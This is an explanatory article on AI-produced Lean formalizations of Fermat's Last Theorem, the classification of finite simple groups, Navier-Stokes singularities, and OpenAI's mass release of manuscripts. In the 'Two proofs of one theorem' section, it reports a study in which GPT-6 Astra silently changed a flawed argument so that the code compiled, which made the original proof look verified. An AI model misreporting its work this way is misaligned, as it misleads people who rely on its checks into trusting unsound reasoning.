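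When work is divided this way, one false statement can waste the effort of every agent that relies on it, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records a false lemma that got past one reviewer on the last day. A second agent caught it by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about. The agents were poor at estimating their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

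The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the attempt, occasionally sent instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The last open card closed at 10 pm on 17 August, and Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The final tree had 29,511 theorems.

That mark was not yet a check of the whole, because the platform compiles each card separately. Anthropic recompiled everything as a single project and then ran a comparator and a second, independently written kernel on it. The company also asked Buzzard to look. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. Then he tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile, and the company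 gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On a machine of that size a clean build takes nearly six hours. The proof compiled, and the comparator accepted it. (Days later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a since-patched bug to make Lean show a bogus short proof as checked.)

Anyone can repeat such a check in principle, but few mathematicians own a computer that could do it. Buzzard wrote that, mathematically, the work "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9 percent sure the theorem was true, and as far as he could tell the code just followed the early literature. But he was excited about what the work showed AI could do with the rest of number theory.

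### Whether the code says what people mean

Even after a successful build, somebody has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is Fermat's Last Theorem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also on Xena, Buzzard gives an example of how this can go wrong. With small changes, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

`Prop` marks this as the definition of a statement, with no proof attached. The second line is the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false, although it looks right and Lean compiles it, because Lean's natural numbers `ℕ` include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Excluding zero only for b and c would not fix the statement, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

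*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the statement the agents proved has three extra conditions, `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`. Without them, the statement would be false and the agents could not have proved it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In a Lean Zulip (2023) discussion, Jireh Loreaux posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that begins by redefining powers so that xⁿ always equals 1. The theorem further down looks normal, but it now means only that 1 + 1 is different from 1. He imagined somebody hiding the redefinition among 500 files of code. Anthropic's comparator run rules out this trick, because it compared the theorem with a reference file that uses only Mathlib's definitions.

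Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check in this respect. Its statement needs only whole numbers, addition, powers and order, so strange definitions in the middle of the proof cannot change its meaning. Asher found some by having AI agents compare parts of the code with the papers behind it, and a second set of agents challenge the findings. In the 1995 exposition, a curve is modular if it has any of several equivalent geometric properties. The Lean definition requires only the match between counts and coefficients, and the audit found no proof in the code that connects the two definitions. This doesn't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, but a number theorist who wanted to use the code's modularity theorem for something else would first have to work out what it means.

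### The classification of finite simple groups

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a transformation in the collection, and each can be undone by a transformation in the collection. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. All finite groups are built from simple groups, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists every finite simple group: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, 16 infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

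Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In a Lean Zulip (2024) discussion, one participant proposed the classification as a standard challenge for AI, because the proof seemed hopelessly long for people to formalize. Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reported in early September that a team based at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize four theorems that are steps toward the classification, in 994,000 lines. One of them had taken 15 people six years to formalize. Yuan Zhou, a member of the team, said that a complete formalization was still very far off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced that it had completed one. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines.

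Stating the theorem in Lean requires defining everything on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement is in a separate library, Tau Ceti. According to the library's own description, AI writes and reviews the code, while people set the roadmaps and can raise issues. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of the library. Buzzard estimates that around 5,600 of them contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups. Testa (2026) warned in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written definitions tend to stray from the intended meaning more often than human ones do.

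Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the code for a sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that is too loose only makes the theorem easier to prove. If the code for "group of Lie type" also covered groups that don't belong, Axiom could still have proved the statement.

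Independent definitions would help test Tau Ceti's. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that they are simple and have the right number of elements. A Lean proof that these groups are the same as Tau Ceti's would test both sets of definitions. Another possible comparison is with *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), a human-written statement of the classification without the proofs.

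Unlike the Fermat project, this one found a serious fault in the literature. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the largest in the proof of the unbalanced group theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains what the theorem is about. A subgroup N of a group G is normal if g⁻¹ng is in N for every n in N and every g in G. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the one that contains only the identity. O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. An involution is an element t, other than the identity, that is its own inverse, and its centralizer C(t) is the set of elements of G that commute with t. G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

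For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that can be made with an even number of swaps form a simple group G. Let t be the rearrangement that swaps card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. The two ways of cycling cards 5, 6 and 7 commute with t. Together with the rearrangement that changes nothing, they form a normal subgroup of C(t), so O(C(t)) has at least three elements. But O(G) has only one, because G is simple and has an even number of elements, so G is unbalanced.

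The theorem classifies all groups of this sort, and the proof of the full classification depends on it. While formalizing the published 1986 proof, Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion it relies on. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it a different way. But the classification had rested on a faulty argument for four decades, while other mathematicians relied on the result.

### Formalizing everything

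Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc., who asks people to imagine the next trillion lines of code, launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project four days after the Fermat announcement. The project aims to translate "all known math into formal code".

The unbalanced group theorem is probably the best argument for doing this. Nobody knows how many other published proofs have a similar fault, and a machine check finds such faults even when nobody suspected them. Buzzard has similar doubts about the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory. He points to papers that assume results "known to the experts", and he looks forward to seeing exactly what they assume. Anthropic adds that formal proofs would save referees work and may be the only feasible way to keep up with the proofs AI now produces. The cost is also falling. In a small experiment, the company's researchers used three personal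 Claude subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

In October, seven people with long experience of formalization, including Buzzard, published *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They too want nearly all of mathematics in formal code, but they object to producing it as quickly as possible. They argue that when a theorem is not in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They cite the sphere-packing project, whose original team tried to clean up the code that Gauss had written for dimension 8. The team found this more trouble than it was worth, threw the code away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect that the Fermat code, too, will probably have little lasting value.

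An assessment that Claude wrote at Anthropic's request about two weeks after the run supports them on this point. Claude judged the code unreadable as mathematics. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and Wiles are restricted versions that, according to the project's own documentation, should not be cited as the general results. The code also takes a lot of work to maintain. When Anthropic moved it to a version of Lean three releases newer, 19 percent of the proof files needed individual repair. At the speed of the Fermat build, the machine that Buzzard borrowed would need about 50 years to compile a trillion lines once.

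Avigad and colleagues go further and say a poor formalization is worse than none. They fear that a failed attempt to formalize all of mathematics would discourage good research, disrupt the norms researchers depend on, and set the field back by decades. The evidence for this is weaker. The sphere-packing team lost time and had good reason to feel badly treated, but it could still discard the code and do the formalization properly. Buzzard is also continuing his project. He plans to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide to the modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will ever do. Lasting damage seems more likely if other projects build on a flawed library, because correcting a definition then means repairing everything that uses it.

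The classification also shows that code can be worth having even if nobody wants to reuse it. Its 43 million lines of code exposed the fault in the 1986 proof, and they did not have to be well organized to do that. There was much less to gain from a check alone for a theorem like Fermat's, which experts had already examined closely.

Avigad and colleagues face a practical problem too, because careful libraries need careful reviewers. Mathlib had more than 2,600 contributions waiting for review in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything AI has written for them. Tau Ceti avoids the queue by using AI reviewers, so its definitions of the sporadic groups were in use before any person was known to have checked them.

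## Navier-Stokes, where the written proof and the checked proof came apart

Mathematicians had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups long before AI formalized them. On 8 September 2026, four days after the Fermat announcement, OpenAI published a result nobody had proved before: the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, can break down. AI had written one proof in prose and another in Lean. Both prove the same theorem, but they use different arguments in places.

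### The problem and the prize

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, in units that make the viscosity 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇·u = 0.

The velocity at each point and time is u, and p is the pressure. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries its own motion along. Δu is the effect of viscosity, or internal friction, which evens out differences in velocity, and f is an outside force such as gravity. The second equation keeps the volume of every portion of fluid constant. Without the viscosity term, these become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no friction.

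The Navier-Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with finite energy, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that its speed at some point grows without bound. A real fluid cannot, because it consists of molecules, so a singularity would be a failure of the equations as a model. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth. Opinion shifted as mathematicians searched for an answer. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

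The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem since 2000. Its official description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them qualifies. According to A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. According to C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically. The prize therefore covers a breakdown with a force, but the force must be smooth, because otherwise one could choose a force that already contains the singularity.

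However, A and C could both be true, because a breakdown under a force doesn't show whether the flow would break down without one. Scientific American reported that most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether the flow breaks down. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) calls the forced version less interesting and says mathematicians expected it to be much easier.

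### A cascade of waves

Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa thought the neglected force might help them find a singularity. Since 2013 most people looking for singularities had used computers to find a flow that nearly breaks down, then proved that the errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't use computers in his 2021 dissertation. By 2023 he and Córdoba had produced a singularity in the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth.

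Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea using an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force needed to produce it. Suppose we already have a flow u₁ with a smooth force. We add a small ripple u₂ of much higher frequency. The extra force this requires is

N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁),

and we choose the ripple so that this difference is almost zero. The existing flow then amplifies the ripple, exponentially in the cases Tao has in mind, while the ripple hardly affects the existing flow. Once the ripple is strong, we treat it as part of the existing flow and add another of higher frequency. If the extra forces shrink fast enough, the limit is a singular flow with a smooth force.

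The amplification comes from shear, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past one another. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, work out a simple model of it. Let σ be the shear from the latest ripple and ν a smaller velocity gradient from the older flow. The two relevant components of a new ripple's velocity, a₁ and a₂, at first satisfy

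da₁/dt = −2νa₂,  da₂/dt = −(σ − ν)a₁.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²a₁/dt² = 2ν(σ − ν)a₁. The ripple can therefore grow at the exponential rate √(2ν(σ − ν)), which increases with the shear. The ripple also turns as it grows, and the next one starts when this one is oriented to amplify it.

A ripple can be slow and still have a strong shear, because its velocity gradient is roughly its speed times its frequency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nth ripple has speed 2⁻ⁿ and frequency 8ⁿ, so its gradient is 4ⁿ. If the next ripple takes time 4⁻ⁿ to grow, the growth times add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so infinitely many ripples can grow in a third of a unit of time. Their speeds add up to only 1, while their gradients increase without limit. In the Euler singularity that Alpöge and colleagues construct, the speed also stays bounded while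 the rate of spin at one point becomes infinite.

Making the force smooth is harder than making it small. Each derivative multiplies an error of frequency k by about k, so the errors must shrink faster than every power of k grows. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) describes how to achieve this by adding smaller ripples to cancel the roughest part of the force, then more to cancel the roughest part of what is left. The number of these corrections goes to infinity as the singularity approaches.

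### The first week of September

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year extending this programme using language models from several companies. They describe the work as a private collaboration. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a proof that a singularity can form in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had checked it in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began making it readable before anyone else saw it.

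OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents received different versions of the Navier-Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents working on an easier problem took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can develop a singularity without any force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Its staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass useful findings between groups.

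A group of about 10,000 agents finished the forced Navier-Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof, and Liu puts the formal version at about 230,000 lines. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

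Buckmaster and Alpöge published first, just before midnight on 7 September, because they had learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. They released papers on singularities with smooth forces for the Euler equations and two simpler systems, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". OpenAI's announcement followed about 12 hours later. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, observed that both sides were using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

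Buckmaster's release came with a statement about his dealings with OpenAI. He says he wrote to a mathematician there on 3 September and spoke to the company twice on 6 September. He says he first heard that the model had simply been given the problem, then learned during the calls that a whole team had been trying various approaches. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. He turned down two proposals, one to publish on consecutive days and the other to write up OpenAI's result without Alpöge as a co-author. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* takes its title from the reply he says he got when he threatened to go public. He added that he was accusing nobody and did not know whether OpenAI had used his and Alpöge's data.

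Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast. OpenAI says it contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement and that it recognises their priority on forced Euler. It also says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it concedes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

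The two accounts agree that a rumour started OpenAI's effort and that people guided it. Outsiders cannot settle the question about training data. Buckmaster took OpenAI's choice of the forced problem as a warning sign, since hardly anyone else was working on it. That is weak evidence, because statements C and D include the force and OpenAI gave those statements to some of its agents. The degree of similarity between the proofs is better evidence.

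### A collapsing vortex

Viscosity damps a ripple at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency, so a cascade that works for Euler can die out in Navier-Stokes. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how OpenAI's construction gets around this. It begins with a vortex that spirals inward, speeds up and stretches into a thin thread. The vortex alone is not enough, because sustaining it would require a force that becomes infinite at the singularity.

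Rapidly oscillating pulses in a ring around the core replace that force. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it transports depends on products of velocities, and the average of cos² is ½. A pulse of amplitude a therefore transports momentum in proportion to a². Shear in the vortex amplifies each pulse, and viscosity then damps it, so it acts only briefly and in a small region. Since a² is never negative, the pulses can supply momentum only in a limited range of directions, and the vortex has to be designed so that the missing momentum falls within that range. Repeated corrections then reduce the error until the remaining force is smooth. If the singularity occurs at time 1, the top speed grows at least as fast as a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), for a fixed positive δ below 1/200.

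Lei and Ren contrast this with the cascades, in which each layer amplifies a finer one, but Laín-Sanclemente lists OpenAI's paper among the layer cascades. The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is clearer in OpenAI's Euler proof, which adds oscillating layers one after another. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (Zheng, 2026) explains this construction in detail. OpenAI gave its Euler proof to the Navier-Stokes agents, so some of the influence probably carried over, though the vortex and its pulses are more than a light edit of the forced Euler argument. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

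OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) reserves the decision to award it to the institute. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a solution must first appear in an approved publication, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance.

### Two proofs of one theorem

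The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture did not verify the original written proof, because Hales's team had reworked the argument. OpenAI's Lean code also differs from its paper in places, so the machine check does not cover every step of the paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with the school-level claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 although p(0) = 1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The model returned code that compiled because it had silently switched to the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Somebody who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

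The usual way of producing such code makes this kind of mismatch more likely. An AI drafts a Lean proof using the prose as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean never compares the code with the prose. If a step in the prose is wrong, the AI can get a proof accepted only by departing from that step.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper with the Lean code, by hand and with GPT-6 Astra's help, and described two mismatches. The first concerns Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation of the form

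(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for a periodic function φ, where F has average zero. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of φ requires m + 4 derivatives of F. In the Lean code it requires m + 5, which makes the Lean result weaker.

The paper's argument breaks F into waves with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. For nonzero k, the size of this number is at least a constant divided by 1 + |k|, so the division enlarges a wave by at most about a factor of |k|. Four extra derivatives of F supply a factor of |k|⁻⁴, which leaves |k|⁻³, and the sum of this over all nonzero k is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate and so needs one more derivative. The paper's reasoning is correct and easy to verify by hand. The difference does not affect the main theorem, since five derivatives are enough for the Lean proof.

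The second mismatch is more substantial and occurs in a lemma showing that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Both versions have to bound a quantity involving the pressure. The paper cites a theorem to get a bound that depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities in a certain region. The Lean proof uses a more elementary special case instead, and its bound also depends on the gradient of that difference. The two bounds are not interchangeable, and no machine has checked the paper's argument for its bound.

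Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Liu describes their objection as being about the formal statement, but their examples concern steps inside the proof. OpenAI describes its code repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. Read narrowly, "the results" are the main theorems, which the code does prove. Bastounis and colleagues advise that the written proof still needs ordinary refereeing, and they are right whether or not these particular lemmas are correct.

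They also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, and that the general problem is harder than any computational problem. One difficulty is that prose can refer to things that do not exist. An example is "the least natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers". No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's operation for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation can compile and lead to proofs about a meaningless number. No algorithm can always determine whether such an object exists, and therefore whether it should refuse to translate.

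This result is about a translator that must handle every possible text, so someone can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the three did themselves. Their practical example is more worrying. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56 percent of the target statements in one of the books had been formalized. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

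### Whether an unread solution spoils a problem

On 3 September, while the agents were still working, Terence Tao argued that an AI solution could harm the study of fluids. A proof that a singularity can or cannot form would have little effect on weather forecasting or engineering, where people already know the limits of their simulations, but mathematicians could hope to gain new methods from it. Tao had seen the problem as a promising one for AI assistance, which might both solve it and prepare for further progress. He now thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear in a form that spoiled the problem as a source of further advances. In his post of 7 September, he called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for understanding.

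If he was right, specialists would have a true theorem but no ideas they could use, and less reason to look for any. By late November, this had not happened with the September results. Zheng's account of OpenAI's Euler proof appeared on 1 October, about three weeks after the proof. Lei and Ren wrote a two-part account of the Navier-Stokes proof, for which they "claim no original mathematical contribution". Laín-Sanclemente gave seminars on cascades at four universities and published his notes because people asked for them.

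New theorems also followed in October, when Zheng and Mimi Dai each posted a proof that solutions to the equation for flow through a porous medium can develop a singularity without any force. A November paper, *Sharp Finite-Time Blow-Up for Unforced Axisymmetric Euler Without Swirl via Multiscale Data* (2026), cites Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on Euler.

The best evidence against Tao's fear came on 27 November, when Lei and Ren (2026) moved from explaining OpenAI's proof to changing it in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. They redesigned the outer part of the vortex, which made several stages of the construction unnecessary. They also replaced OpenAI's successive pulse corrections with equations that determine the corrections for neighbouring scales together. The new proof is more than 110 pages long. It also shows that the force can be as small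 as one likes. Near the singularity, the force fades faster than any power of the distance, so one can start just before the breakdown and rescale the solution to make the force tiny, though the fluid then starts in motion instead of at rest. This partly answers the complaint that a forced singularity is uninteresting.

Some of this supports Tao's view. Zheng had written papers with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so he already knew the kind of argument he was explaining. Tao learned the main ideas of the forced Euler proof from Buckmaster in a half-hour phone call. The AI proofs came at the end of a human research programme, and people who had worked on it could understand them. A solution with no such programme behind it might have been much harder to understand. Nobody can know which methods people would have invented if the problem had stayed open for another decade.

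On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that they had proved, with heavy use of AI, that the Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity without any force. This was the question most experts had wanted answered. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks their proof as less digested than the readable proof for unforced Euler that the pair had written with Matei Coiculescu. The Euler proof extends the cascade but has no force to absorb the errors, so it removes them by adjusting the fluid's initial velocity.

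For the unforced Navier-Stokes proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof uses neither the cascade nor OpenAI's pulses. Experts had thought this route might work, and it resembles the computer-based approach that had dominated the field since 2013. The Lean code is about 600,000 lines long. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper still needed a proper rewrite. Liu noted in November that the numerical part had not yet been released, so other specialists could not study how the approximate flow was built.

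## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI started training the model behind its Navier-Stokes proof on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems, and the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI gave no details of those results at the time. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Specialists had needed weeks to explain the Navier-Stokes proof, and the new manuscripts contained results from most areas of mathematics.

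The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, each on one problem or a few closely related ones. One group is about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even roughly optimal solutions to certain problems. According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), this group contains a proof of the conjecture and separate papers that prove some of its best-known consequences directly. In one of the lighter groups, the model works out how a player on a grid can complete a snake-shaped pattern of six squares in 21 moves.

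The result that drew the most attention was about the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis puts every one of them on the strip's centre line. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that until October mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge that keeps getting narrower. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero lies within 1/8 of either edge, which clears a quarter of the strip. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Another number theorist, Frank Calegari, said nobody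 had imagined that one could prove so much without also getting the full hypothesis. (AI proved the full hypothesis the next month.)

### One prompt and three hours

The Navier-Stokes proof had taken about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results took one agent and one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI says the zeta paper did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing.

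These figures cover only the attempts that produced a result. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the model ran for about 12,000 hours in all, or 32 hours for every publishable result. At Leech and colleagues' prices, that would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Even the top of that range is comparable with what the company spent on the Navier-Stokes problem alone.

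Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 percent. But the 372 results include partial ones, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes as making "substantial progress" on a problem. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Counting only the full solutions, of which there are about 234, gives a rate of about 6 percent.

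This rate measures how often a fairly short attempt at a problem on OpenAI's list produced something the company thought worth publishing. It isn't an error rate, since a wrong proof counts as a success until somebody finds the mistake. It also depends heavily on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45 percent, but nobody can compare the two figures without knowing whether the problems were equally hard. A failure after a few hours also doesn't show that the model can't solve a problem, since the Navier-Stokes problem took the agents 88 hours.

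The rate is still impressive, because specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems, some of them for decades. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching and which are often easy to check. Leech and colleagues also report that the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though AI drew up that ranking too.

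### What the Lean code covers

OpenAI warned in the repository that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." How far readers can rely on a result therefore depends on whether it comes with Lean code and what that code proves.

The published figures for Lean code look inconsistent because they count different things. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent have a complete Lean proof. This probably means about 156 of the 372 problems, since the figure appears in a list about them. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena in November, put the share at around 45 percent, but he was counting manuscripts that came with any Lean code, finished or not, which is about 325 of the 722. He also counted 290 theorems with code, fewer than the 325 manuscripts, perhaps because several manuscripts can deal with the same theorem, and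 OpenAI had said it would keep adding code after the release.

Buzzard found that in about 38 of those 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. His impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete and included whatever it had. In the other 252 or so, the code is at least meant to formalize the main result.

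Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. Algebraists attach to each point of a curve or surface a ring, meaning a system of objects that one can add and multiply, and this ring has a multiplicity, a whole number that measures how badly behaved the point is. A smooth point has multiplicity 1. The curve y² = x³ comes to a sharp tip where x and y are both 0, and the multiplicity there is 2. Lech conjectured that if a ring R of this kind maps into another, S, in a way that algebraists call flat and local, then

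e(R) ≤ e(S),

where e is the multiplicity. In other words, passing to S can never make the point better behaved. OpenAI's paper is meant to prove this in full generality.

The Lean code for the paper compiles, so a catalogue that marks which papers have code would list it as formalized. But the main theorem in the code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result already. The evidence for the conjecture is still the written proof, which has to go through ordinary refereeing. A comparator does not help here, because the reference file for this paper contains the corollary.

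The marks in *OpenAI Math Collection* are even less informative because each applies to a whole group, which may contain several papers. A group is marked if the repository contains a formalization for it.

The zeta paper is much better supported. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a wrong definition. Somebody outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. Few of the other results had received this much attention. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended theorems. In mid-November Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, the first being whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. He observed that nobody had gone through these questions systematically for many of OpenAI's papers, though he knew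 of no reason to expect the code to fail.

### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three were withdrawn because of the same sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two used. One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is another of the Millennium problems. None of the three had Lean code, in which the step with the wrong sign would not have compiled.

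Normally, other people have years to use a paper and notice any errors before another paper relies on it. OpenAI published papers together with the papers they depend on, so nobody had that chance.

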